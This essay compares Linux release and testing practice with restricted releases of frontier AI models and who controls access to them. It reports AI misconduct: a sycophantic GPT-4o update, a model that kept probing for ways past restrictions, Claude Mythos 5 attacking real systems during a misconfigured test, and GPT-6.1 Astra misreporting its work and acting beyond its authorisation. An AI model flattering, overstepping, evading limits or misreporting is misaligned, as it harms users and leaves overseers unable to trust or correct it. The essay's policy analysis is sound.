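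That is not long compared with the time it takes to repair software. Suppose a defender with a restricted model finds a flaw on the first day, and the software's developer needs the full 90 days that Anthropic usually allows before it publishes the details. If open-weight models catch up after 64 days, attackers can look for the same flaw 26 days before the fix is ready. If they catch up after 150 days, distributors and users have 60 days to package and install the fix. If the flaw were found on day 60 instead, the fix would not be ready until day 150, leaving no time to package and install it.

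Project Glasswing had roughly this much time. It began in April, and less than five months later anyone could download GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". GLM-5.3 still scored slightly lower on Epoch's index, at 160 against 165, so the head start had perhaps not quite run out. Even so, by early November maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Mantell and Stewart reported that Google gave partners only thirteen days with Gemini 4 Argon before releasing it to everyone on 13 October. Selected defenders had at most thirteen days with Gemini 4 Carbon. Both periods were far shorter than any of these lags, so Google gave up most of the head start it could have offered.

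The head start can be somewhat longer than the table shows. Raschka counted only public models, and a company's partners may get a model weeks before the public does. An open-weight model with the same benchmark score may also be less useful to an attacker in practice. For example, AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders, so success there does not prove that a model could break into a well-guarded company.

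Restricting any one model therefore loses most of its value within months, but hosted models keep improving in the meantime. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had reached 171 on the cybersecurity index. A company that always restricts its newest model can keep giving defenders a few months to use abilities that attackers cannot yet download. Defenders then have to repair software at that pace indefinitely, and most have not managed it so far.

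### Stolen weights

If someone stole the weights of Mythos 5.2, the head start could end in a day. The thief could run the model without Anthropic's classifiers or monitoring, and Anthropic could not switch that copy off.

In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers it had approved, but about a week later a copy was circulating on file-sharing networks. A single leak was enough to make the weights available to everyone. Vetting works better for hosted models, because an approved customer who misbehaves can pass on answers or a password but not the model itself.

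The owner of a hosted model still has to guard the weights from outsiders and from its own staff. A large model can fit on a portable drive. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters stored at two bytes each, would take up 640 gigabytes. In 2024, Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND described 38 ways to attack a company that holds valuable weights, including bribing employees and breaking into its computers.

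A theft might also stay secret. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so defenders knew they had to hurry. An intelligence service that had stolen a model would have strong reason to keep quiet, and defenders might plan as if they had several more months than they did.

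## What do early users reveal before a wider release?

Early users reveal common faults in both Linux and AI models, but a Linux user can also find the cause of a fault and fix it. A model's user can report a bad answer, but only the developer can change the model. A small preview is also likely to miss rare faults, faults that people enjoy, and abuse by the kind of person the developer kept out.

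### From a crash to a test

Suppose an update to Tumbleweed makes the file manager crash whenever a folder's name contains an accented letter. A user can start the computer from the snapshot before the update and see that the crash is gone. Anyone with the same version can reproduce the crash, and the source code and its history are public. If programmers made 1,000 changes between the working version and the broken one, somebody can find the change responsible in about ten tries by repeatedly testing the version halfway through the remaining range. Anyone can then submit a fix and propose a test in which openQA opens such a folder. A later snapshot with the same fault should fail that test.

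Few users do all of this, and most never report anything. But different people can do different steps, and none of them has to work for SUSE.

A user of a hosted model may not be able to reproduce a fault, because the same request can produce different answers. If a request goes wrong once in 200 tries, the user has to repeat it about 600 times for a 95% chance of seeing the problem again. The answer may also depend on system instructions or classifiers that the user cannot see.

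*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) defines black-box access as access that lets an outsider send requests and observe the outputs but nothing else. White-box access includes the weights, design, training data and development documents. Anyone who installs Tumbleweed has something close to white-box access to the whole system.

A company can still collect the bad answers it receives and try the same requests on every new model to help it decide whether to switch. A developer can do the same on a larger scale, but such a test gives weaker protection than one in openQA. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford warned that training a model to do better on the tests that exposed a problem does not necessarily remove the cause. A programmer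 could also cheat on the folder test by writing an exception for that one folder, but a reviewer would see it in the code. Nobody can read a model's weights to check whether training fixed the problem or only the answers to the test.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over two days, 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI's first account of the problem.

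A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update came about. It was one of a series of updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, each combining many small changes that OpenAI had tested separately. Part of the training was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

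A simplified example shows how this could cause trouble. Let the total reward be

*R* = (1 − *w*)*q* + *wu*,

where *q* is the score for quality, *u* is the score for how much users like the answer, and *w* is the weight given to users' ratings. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 with users, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If *w* is 0.1, the honest answer wins by 0.77 to 0.63. If *w* is 0.4, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. Neither answer has changed, but the training now favours the other one.

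Each of OpenAI's changes had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The model's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effect worse. openSUSE puts related changes into one staging project to catch this sort of interaction. OpenAI also tested the combined model.

| Check | What it covered | Result in April 2025 |
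|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | How the model felt to experienced staff in use | Some testers thought its behaviour slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | No specific test for sycophancy |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |

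OpenAI's expert testers had not named sycophancy as the problem, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The company had to decide whether to hold back the update because of their impressions, even though the measurements were good. It released the update because the users who had tried it liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

A larger trial might not have helped. Crashes annoy users, so their complaints point towards the fault. But if a model calls a user's bad business plan brilliant, the user may press thumbs-up and discover the mistake months later. More users would have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much people liked the flattery. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings both to train the model and to judge the result, so the ratings were unlikely to reveal an error that came from training on them.

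OpenAI watched the early reactions over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then changed its release rules so that problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a release, even if the evidence was a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. openSUSE also lets its developers overrule tests, but they do so to release software despite a failure. OpenAI added tests for sycophancy and promised to announce even small updates, with their known limitations. It also planned an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which volunteers would try a model and comment on it directly. This would be closer to Tumbleweed than an A/B test is, because the users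 would have chosen to take part and could describe problems in their own words.

The developer Simon Willison found OpenAI's first account rather thin but was delighted with the second, which he compared to a good postmortem of a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality (Willison, 2025). The second account is candid, but it omits how many testers had doubts and how many users were in the trial, so outsiders cannot judge how strong the warning was.

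### What 150 organisations would notice

AI companies now often start with selected organisations instead of a random sample of the public. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra would go first to a limited set of organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak Access programme, and to paying ChatGPT users and developers "in the coming days". It was the first model OpenAI had classed as "critical" in cybersecurity, meaning it might find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human help. OpenAI had delayed the release to run more safety tests, and it limited the strongest cybersecurity abilities to a small group of trusted testers. The selected organisations would have only a few days with the rest of the model before its wider release.

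The soak-time formula gives a rough idea of what a longer early release could reveal. If 150 organisations, about as many as joined Project Glasswing when Anthropic extended it to more than fifteen countries, each had ten people using a model for 30 days, the total would be 45,000 user-days. If each user had a one-in-a-thousand chance of encountering a particular fault each day, somebody would almost certainly encounter it. If the chance were one in a million, there is a 96% chance that nobody would. A service with 100 million daily users would expose about 100 people to the second fault on its first day.

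The real preview may be less likely to reveal faults, because ten colleagues often give a model much the same work. If each organisation counted as only one independent user, the rarer fault would have an over 99% chance of going unnoticed, and even the common one would have a 1% chance.

The choice of organisations also affects what a preview reveals. Security firms are well placed to notice that a model misreads code or that a classifier blocks legitimate work, but they are unlikely to notice how the model answers a lonely teenager or what happens when someone relies on its advice for many months. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. A preview among banks and software companies would have shown little of this use.

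A small group can still find a great deal if its members watch closely. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that was built to work alone for very long periods and that disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that earlier tests had missed. Previous models usually stopped at a restriction, but this one often kept looking for a way past it. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the training and monitoring, and then restored limited access for staff.

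In the formula, these users had a high *r*, the daily chance that one person exposes the fault, because they could inspect a whole run, including the model's written reasoning. An ordinary customer might see only the finished work. Andres Freund had a similar advantage with xz. The people who saw the failures also worked for the only company that could change the model, so they didn't have to persuade an outside supplier that the problem was real.

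The formula works much less well for attackers, who look for weaknesses on purpose, change their methods after each failure and copy what works for others. Once one of them publishes a jailbreak, the chance that the next person can use it rises from almost nothing to near certainty.

Vetting widens this gap. If a developer admits only honest organisations, a month without abuse may simply reflect their honesty, and is little evidence of how well the safeguards will resist everyone else. Developers therefore hire people to attack their models. OpenAI used its own staff and outsiders to test GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks. Such testers are useful, but they are few and stop when their contracts end. Anthropic's paid testers had found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, yet researchers at Amazon soon got past its safeguards in a narrower way.

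### When the test was on the real internet

Another weakness of tests before release is that a model's behaviour may depend on what it takes the setting to be. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests. Each model had been assigned to retrieve hidden information from another computer. Anthropic's instructions told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet.

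In one case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository. The package stayed up for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers showed the year as 2026. A different, unreleased model stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

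Anthropic at first mostly blamed the setup, because the models had apparently acted on a false belief that their instructions had encouraged. In September, after finding a fourth case, from January, it withdrew that explanation, saying it had relied too heavily on what the models had written about their beliefs. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence without the preceding steps, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. When they edited the record to make it more obvious that the internet was real, the model still attacked, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now described the reasoning as biased towards whatever let the model continue its task.

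Under either explanation, a model's behavior in a simulation may not show what it would do elsewhere. Anthropic ran into this problem again when it recreated the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true. The lower rate is encouraging, but it doesn't show how often they would attack a real company.

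Ordinary software can also behave differently during a test, as the xz backdoor did when it stayed inactive under some debugging tools. But someone wrote that behaviour into xz, and a reader of the code could find it. Nobody deliberately gave Mythos 5 a rule about simulations, and Anthropic looked for a single cause in the model's training but found none. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. The company has since added a test with a similar faulty setup, and thinks other gaps probably remain.

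### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Tests can nevertheless stop a release. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help, so OpenAI gave up a product customers would probably have wanted.

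OpenAI scrapped the release because the model had done worse than its predecessor on deception and on what the company calls scope authorisation, according to Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, Wall Street Journal). The model did not always tell users truthfully what it had or had not done. It would also go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even where that might be unsafe.

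These two faults are worse together. If an assistant wrongly deletes files and says so, the user can restore them from a backup, but if it reports that it changed nothing, the user may not check until the backup is gone.

OpenAI appears to have kept its 2025 promise to let behaviour block a release. At the time of the GPT-4o update, it had used its deception tests mostly to track progress, and they did not directly block a launch. OpenAI has also moved some checks earlier. GPT-6 Astra had to pass a test of its alignment, meaning how well it does what people want, before staff could use it. On the day of the cancellation, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should need structured safety documents even to continue a frontier model's reinforcement learning.

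Much less is known about the standard itself. OpenAI named the two areas but did not publish the scores, the tests or the size of decline it would have tolerated. Barez welcomed the decision but said OpenAI had not publicly explained its terms and that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, told the Science Media Centre that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

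openSUSE's gate is far easier to inspect. When openQA rejected five Tumbleweed snapshots in October 2025, outsiders could look up the failed tests on a public website, with screenshots and logs, and could read the tests' own code. They could then argue that a test was wrong, or that the developers should not have overruled it. OpenAI has a reason to keep its test questions private, since a later model might learn the answers in training, and then a good score would mean little. That is a weaker reason for withholding the scores and the passing mark.

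A cancelled launch is good evidence that the release gate can stop a product, because the company gave something up by cancelling. It does not show that the gate's threshold is right. To judge that, an outsider would also have to know how close the released models came to failing and whether anyone at OpenAI argued against releasing them.

### What users pay for being watched

A developer has to see what its users do to notice abuse. By default, Anthropic requires customers using Mythos models to let it keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring. One request may look harmless, while a month of requests from the same account shows somebody preparing an attack. Keeping the data also lets a company that learns of a new jailbreak search the past 30 days for earlier uses of it.

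The customers who most need Mythos may also have the most to lose when Anthropic stores their requests. A security firm's requests can include a client's source code and a list of unfixed flaws, and a stored copy gives thieves a second place to find them. Some customers therefore have agreements under which Anthropic retains nothing.

Anthropic plans an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would store prompts and answers in the customer's own infrastructure and run automated monitoring on them there. Until it is ready, eligible members of the Cyber Verification Program who already have a zero-retention agreement can keep that agreement for Mythos 5.2. For those customers, Anthropic presumably relies more on vetting and on classifiers that act while the model is answering.

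openSUSE's download servers receive update requests from Tumbleweed users, but those users don't have to share what they write, run or search for. After a crash, they decide whether to report it and which logs to attach. SUSE's paying customers register their servers to get updates, which gives SUSE some details about the machines but not the documents on them.

This privacy also means that openSUSE learns of a fault only if someone reports it, and it could not tell whether anyone had exploited the xz backdoor. Anthropic could search a month of Mythos requests for signs of a similar attack. A bank may reasonably prefer SUSE's arrangement for its customers' records, but it cannot get quite the same privacy from a hosted model. Even under a zero-retention agreement, every request must pass through the computers that run the model.

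## Who decides who is let in?

Anyone can download Tumbleweed or Leap without giving a name or a reason. SUSE can refuse to sell someone an SLE subscription, with its support and assurance, but that person can still install Leap. Someone has to decide who may use a restricted AI model, and a rejected applicant has no equivalent of Leap to use instead. AI companies made nearly all of these decisions themselves until June 2026, when the US government began to take part.

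### How Red Hat limited its source code

Enterprise Linux has had its own dispute about access. Red Hat used to publish the exact source code of RHEL for anyone to download. AlmaLinux and Rocky Linux compiled it into nearly identical systems and gave them away, and Oracle sold support for its own version. In June 2023, Red Hat announced that it would publish RHEL-related source code only through CentOS Stream, which runs slightly ahead of RHEL. Customers and partners could still get the exact source through the customer portal.

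Red Hat wanted to protect its income. Mike McGrath, a vice-president there, wrote at the time that the company paid for years of backporting and testing, and that it saw no value in others rebuilding the result without adding anything. Critics answered that Red Hat had built its own product largely from outsiders' code.

The change seemed to comply with the licences. The GNU General Public License, which covers the Linux kernel and many other packages, entitles only people who receive a program to its source code, and lets them pass that source on. But Red Hat's subscription agreement allowed the company to end the subscription of a customer who did so. That customer would keep the code already received but lose future updates.

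AlmaLinux gave up making an exact copy of RHEL and settled for a system that runs the same programs. Rocky Linux said it could get the source from Red Hat's public container images and from rented cloud servers. SUSE announced in July that it would spend more than $10 million developing its own version of RHEL. In August it founded the Open Enterprise Linux Association (OpenELA) with Oracle and CIQ. On 2 November OpenELA published source code that anyone can download without a subscription and use to build systems compatible with RHEL 8 and 9.

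SUSE had a commercial interest in this, since it sells support for servers that run RHEL. But anyone who objected to Red Hat's decision could soon get compatible code elsewhere, because the licences allowed others to publish it. A security firm that Anthropic refuses can't get Mythos elsewhere, because it has no right to the weights and no group of competitors could rebuild the model from published parts.

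Red Hat also had a simple rule for access. It let in customers and partners, and didn't need to judge whether they were dangerous.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

In June 2026, the White House offices that advise the president on cybersecurity and on science and technology asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small set of government-approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Axios reported that the government had never before asked an American AI company to restrict a model in advance. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns*, the administration thought a staggered release would help intelligence agencies identify threats before criminals and hostile governments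 got the model.

OpenAI started the preview on 26 June. WCCB Charlotte's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, an Associated Press story, reported roughly 20 approved customers. OpenAI did not name any of them.

OpenAI agreed to the request but objected to it publicly. The company wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. It called the preview a short-term step and the best way to reach wide availability within weeks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, had given staff much the same explanation two days earlier, according to The Information.

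OpenAI also considered the model less dangerous than the request might suggest. GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of three versions, had found bugs in Chromium and Firefox and some of the components needed for an attack, but it had not produced a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore placed it below the "critical" level for cybersecurity, which GPT-6 Astra reached later in the year.

CAISI, the government's testing centre, then examined the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. GPT-5.6 went on general release on 9 July, thirteen days after the preview began. Tarre reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 models with new coding push* (2026) that all three versions were available in ChatGPT, Codex and the API.

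It is hard to say who decided this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported, from a source familiar with the matter, that the administration had given OpenAI permission to go ahead. A White House official disputed this, saying no such permission was "required or granted" and that companies alone decided when and how widely to release their models. Yet according to Axios' earlier report, Commerce Secretary Lutnick had wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6. OpenAI said it had "shared" its partners' participation with the government, which could mean anything from sending a list to asking for permission.

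### What the order of 2 June allows

The official relied on *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

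The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" who get it next. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to other trusted partners, so the public could wait considerably longer. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, instead described the period as 30 days before public release.

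The order states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The White House official told Axios that the order bars such requirements, which overstates the text. The section does not create a power to license models, but it leaves in place the powers that agencies have under other laws. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to require a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

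OpenAI's agreement may not have been entirely voluntary. The company had just watched the government force the best models of its main rival, Anthropic, off the market, which gave it a strong reason to agree to a request. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI contrasted its voluntary arrangement with what had happened to Anthropic. GPT-5.6 also went through the process before the 60 days were up, so OpenAI was following a framework that was still incomplete.

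Under the order, trusted partners should promote secure innovation and strengthen the security of critical infrastructure, but it sets out no detailed criteria or application procedure for organisations that want access. The last section specifies that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

### Company or government?

A company has practical advantages as gatekeeper. It knows what its model can do, sees how customers use it and can cut them off within minutes. It can also process many applications quickly. Anthropic, for example, aims to answer requests for Defense Access within two days. A government office that approved customers one at a time would struggle to keep up with applications from thousands of small security firms.

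However, the company earns money from the customers it approves, and some applicants may be its competitors or critics. A government has less of a commercial interest. It may also know from intelligence work that an ordinary-looking firm is a front for a hostile state. And it can apply one rule to every developer, so that an applicant Anthropic refuses can't go to OpenAI instead. Voters can remove a government, but they are unlikely to do so over a list of 20 companies that they have never seen.

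People who work with AI companies disagreed about the June interventions. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Dan Shipper, who runs an AI subscription service, called government involvement "super important" as long as it balanced safety against broad access. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that restrictions could cause the United States to lose its lead over China. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, supported clear regulation but said it was hard to build a business around "a moving target".

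The delay was only thirteen days, and I doubt it affected the race with China much. The greater problem with the GPT-5.6 preview is that OpenAI and the government together were less accountable as gatekeepers than either would have been alone. An excluded organisation could not tell whom to ask, and OpenAI could cite the government's request while the government cited OpenAI's freedom to choose.

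 Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, summed up the complaint in the Associated Press story: "No law. No process. No oversight."

### Who gets left out

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, notes that being named a trusted partner may bring commercial advantages. For example, a large bank with early access can fix its systems while a smaller rival waits.

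Developers can reply that large firms maintain the software most people use, so helping them first protects the most people. This is a good reason to choose the maker of a popular browser, but the reason is how many people use the software, not the size of the firm. The same reasoning would put some tiny projects near the top of the list. Much of Linux depended on xz, which for years had essentially one maintainer, who was unpaid.

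Such maintainers fit badly into programmes designed for organisations. The June order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate, but it doesn't mention volunteers who write software. Anthropic has offered open-source projects free scans and credits, which may suit many maintainers better than direct access to Mythos because they lack time more than anything else.

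Independent researchers have a stronger complaint, because part of their work is to check the developer's claims. If the developer chooses who may test its model, it can leave out its harshest critics. Even among those who get in, some security researchers say it is unclear what type of access they have and how much freedom it gives them to test a model, according to RUSI. A researcher in that position can't be sure whether a failed attack shows that the model is safe or only that a filter was on.

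An American government has no duty to treat foreign users equally. RUSI warns that allies who can lose access to a model overnight will try to build their own or turn to open-weight models, many of them Chinese. Singapore's national programme already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. If a restriction pushes users towards models that nobody monitors, the gatekeeper knows less about what those users do. Governments have always shared sensitive technology with some countries before others, as Washington could point out, but allies usually know which agreement they are relying on.

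### Secret criteria and no appeal

TechSpot reported that the criteria for joining the GPT-5.6 preview were unclear. Some secrecy is reasonable because AI companies might try to game the benchmarks used to regulate them, as Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI startup, told Axios. A company that knew the exact questions in the government's hacking test could train a model to fail them.

This argument applies to the test of the model, not to the rules for choosing customers. Anthropic publishes what applicants to its Cyber Verification Program must prove, and Openwall does the same for the linux-distros mailing list. An impostor who reads the rules still has to produce a convincing record of security work.

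The lack of an appeal mattered little for GPT-5.6, because any appeal would probably have taken longer than thirteen days. It matters more for Mythos, whose restrictions have no end date. If officials reject a firm because of secret intelligence, they can't show the firm the evidence, which makes an appeal difficult. British immigration tribunals deal with a similar problem by appointing special advocates, lawyers with security clearance who see the secret material and argue on behalf of the person it concerns. This system is slow and imperfect, but it allows decisions based on secret evidence to be reviewed.

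RUSI contrasts the June order with the European Union's AI Act. Articles 91 and 92 let the EU's AI Office demand documents from developers and evaluate their models, so a developer can read in advance what the office may ask for. The act is a better model for the government's own access than for the choice of customers, which those articles do not cover.

### A matrix for outside evaluators

The RUSI paper by Hurel and colleagues tries to make access decisions more consistent for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test closed models for safety. It draws on three workshops and the views of 39 experts. Its access–risk matrix lists kinds of access in the rows and security risks in the columns. A risk is "high" if the attack would be significantly harder without that access, "medium" if the access helps noticeably, and "low" if it contributes only indirectly. The table shows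 part of the matrix.

| What the evaluator can do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send requests and read outputs | Medium | Not applicable | High | Low |
| Read the weights and other internals | High | Not applicable | Medium | High |
| Change the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

Suppose an evaluator wants to read a model's weights to look for signs of deception. The matrix rates the risk of theft as high, so the developer looks up the suggested controls. It could let the evaluator work only in a sealed computing environment that blocks exports, log each session and require the evaluator to delete their data afterwards. Login credentials would expire automatically when the work ended. An evaluator who only sends requests would need different precautions, such as a fixed period for attempting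 jailbreaks and an agreement on how to report them.

The main benefit is that the two sides could argue about specifics. A developer would have to name the risk in a request instead of just calling it too risky, and the evaluator could offer a control that reduces that risk.

The developer would still make the decision. The matrix rates the dangers of access but not the value of the evaluation, and the paper deliberately leaves "sufficient access" undefined. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and want them refined using real incidents. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how much access such a framework recommends.

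The matrix also wouldn't help a gatekeeper much in telling ordinary customers apart. Almost all of them can only send requests and read answers, so a bank, a bug hunter and a criminal would all belong in the first row. To distinguish them, the gatekeeper needs rules about people and purposes.

### Regulators who run the tiers

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* would take the decision away from developers. National AI safety institutes or similar bodies would assign each system to one of three tiers and set the conditions of access, and an international standards body would publish common criteria. Developers would have to supply evidence of safety and declare what the system is for.

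The regulator would score a system from 1 to 3 on capability (*C*), autonomy (*A*), the consequences of failure in its field (*D*), and its intended use and demonstrated safety (*S*). The highest score determines the tier:

*T* = max{*T*<sub>C</sub>, *T*<sub>A</sub>, *T*<sub>D</sub>, *T*<sub>S</sub>}.

A company might offer schools a homework assistant whose use points to tier 1 and whose capability points to tier 2. If the assistant can work for hours by itself, with authority to send email and change files, its autonomy may point to tier 3. Because the highest score decides, the assistant would then go into tier 3, which only vetted organisations may use. This rule stops a company from getting a dangerous system into a lower tier by calling it educational. But it could keep many useful assistants from the public because of a single score, unless the company removed some of their autonomy.

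An independent regulator could avoid some of the problems of June 2026 because it would publish its criteria, apply them to every developer and have no product to sell. The proposal includes the caveats that it depends on new institutions and a young science of testing, that restricting frontier models concentrates power, and that some developers elsewhere will publish their weights anyway.

The proposal's formulas narrow access as risk rises but give no values, so the regulator would still have to choose how much risk to tolerate. That is a political decision that companies and governments would lobby over. The proposal also explains how to classify a system in far more detail than how to judge an applicant. A small security firm would learn that a model was in tier 3, but not what the firm had to prove to use it or where to complain if the regulator refused.

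The proposal's comparison with the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the Internet's technical standards, is also doubtful. Companies follow those standards because otherwise their products would not work with everyone else's. But a developer that ignored an access tier would gain customers, so the new body would need legal powers that the task force has never had.

### What openSUSE's public procedures offer

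None of these schemes gives a rejected applicant a good way to object. openSUSE has more practice handling objections, though about packages rather than people. If it turns down a request in Leap's feature tracker, the requester can reply with new evidence, and the next person with the same idea can look up what happened.

An AI company could run its access programme in a similar way. It would tell rejected applicants which published rule they had failed to meet and what evidence might change the result. A reviewer who had not made the first decision would answer objections by a fixed date. The company would regularly publish how many applicants it had refused, on what grounds, and how the results differed by country and size of organisation. For the GPT-5.6 preview, even one page stating the criteria and who had the final say would have answered part of Trahan's complaint without naming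 a customer.

Applicants' files would have to stay private because they may contain passports, client contracts or reasons for suspecting a crime. Thieves could also use a public list of everyone with Specialized Access to choose which accounts to steal. Openwall can discuss applications to linux-distros in public because the applicants are distributions with a public record.

A decision made in public can still be poorly explained. In October 2024, a public change to the Linux kernel's list of maintainers removed about a dozen people with Russian connections. The only reason given was "various compliance requirements". Other developers noticed and protested. The decision was not reversed, but the protest led a senior developer to explain within days that the reason was US sanctions, which gave people an explanation they could examine.

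openSUSE's users can't force SUSE to agree with them, but they can work around its decisions. openSUSE could add KDE's missing packages to Leap itself, much as OpenELA could publish code that Red Hat no longer gave to the public. A firm that is refused Mythos has no such remedy, which makes a fair appeal more important for it than for a Linux packager.
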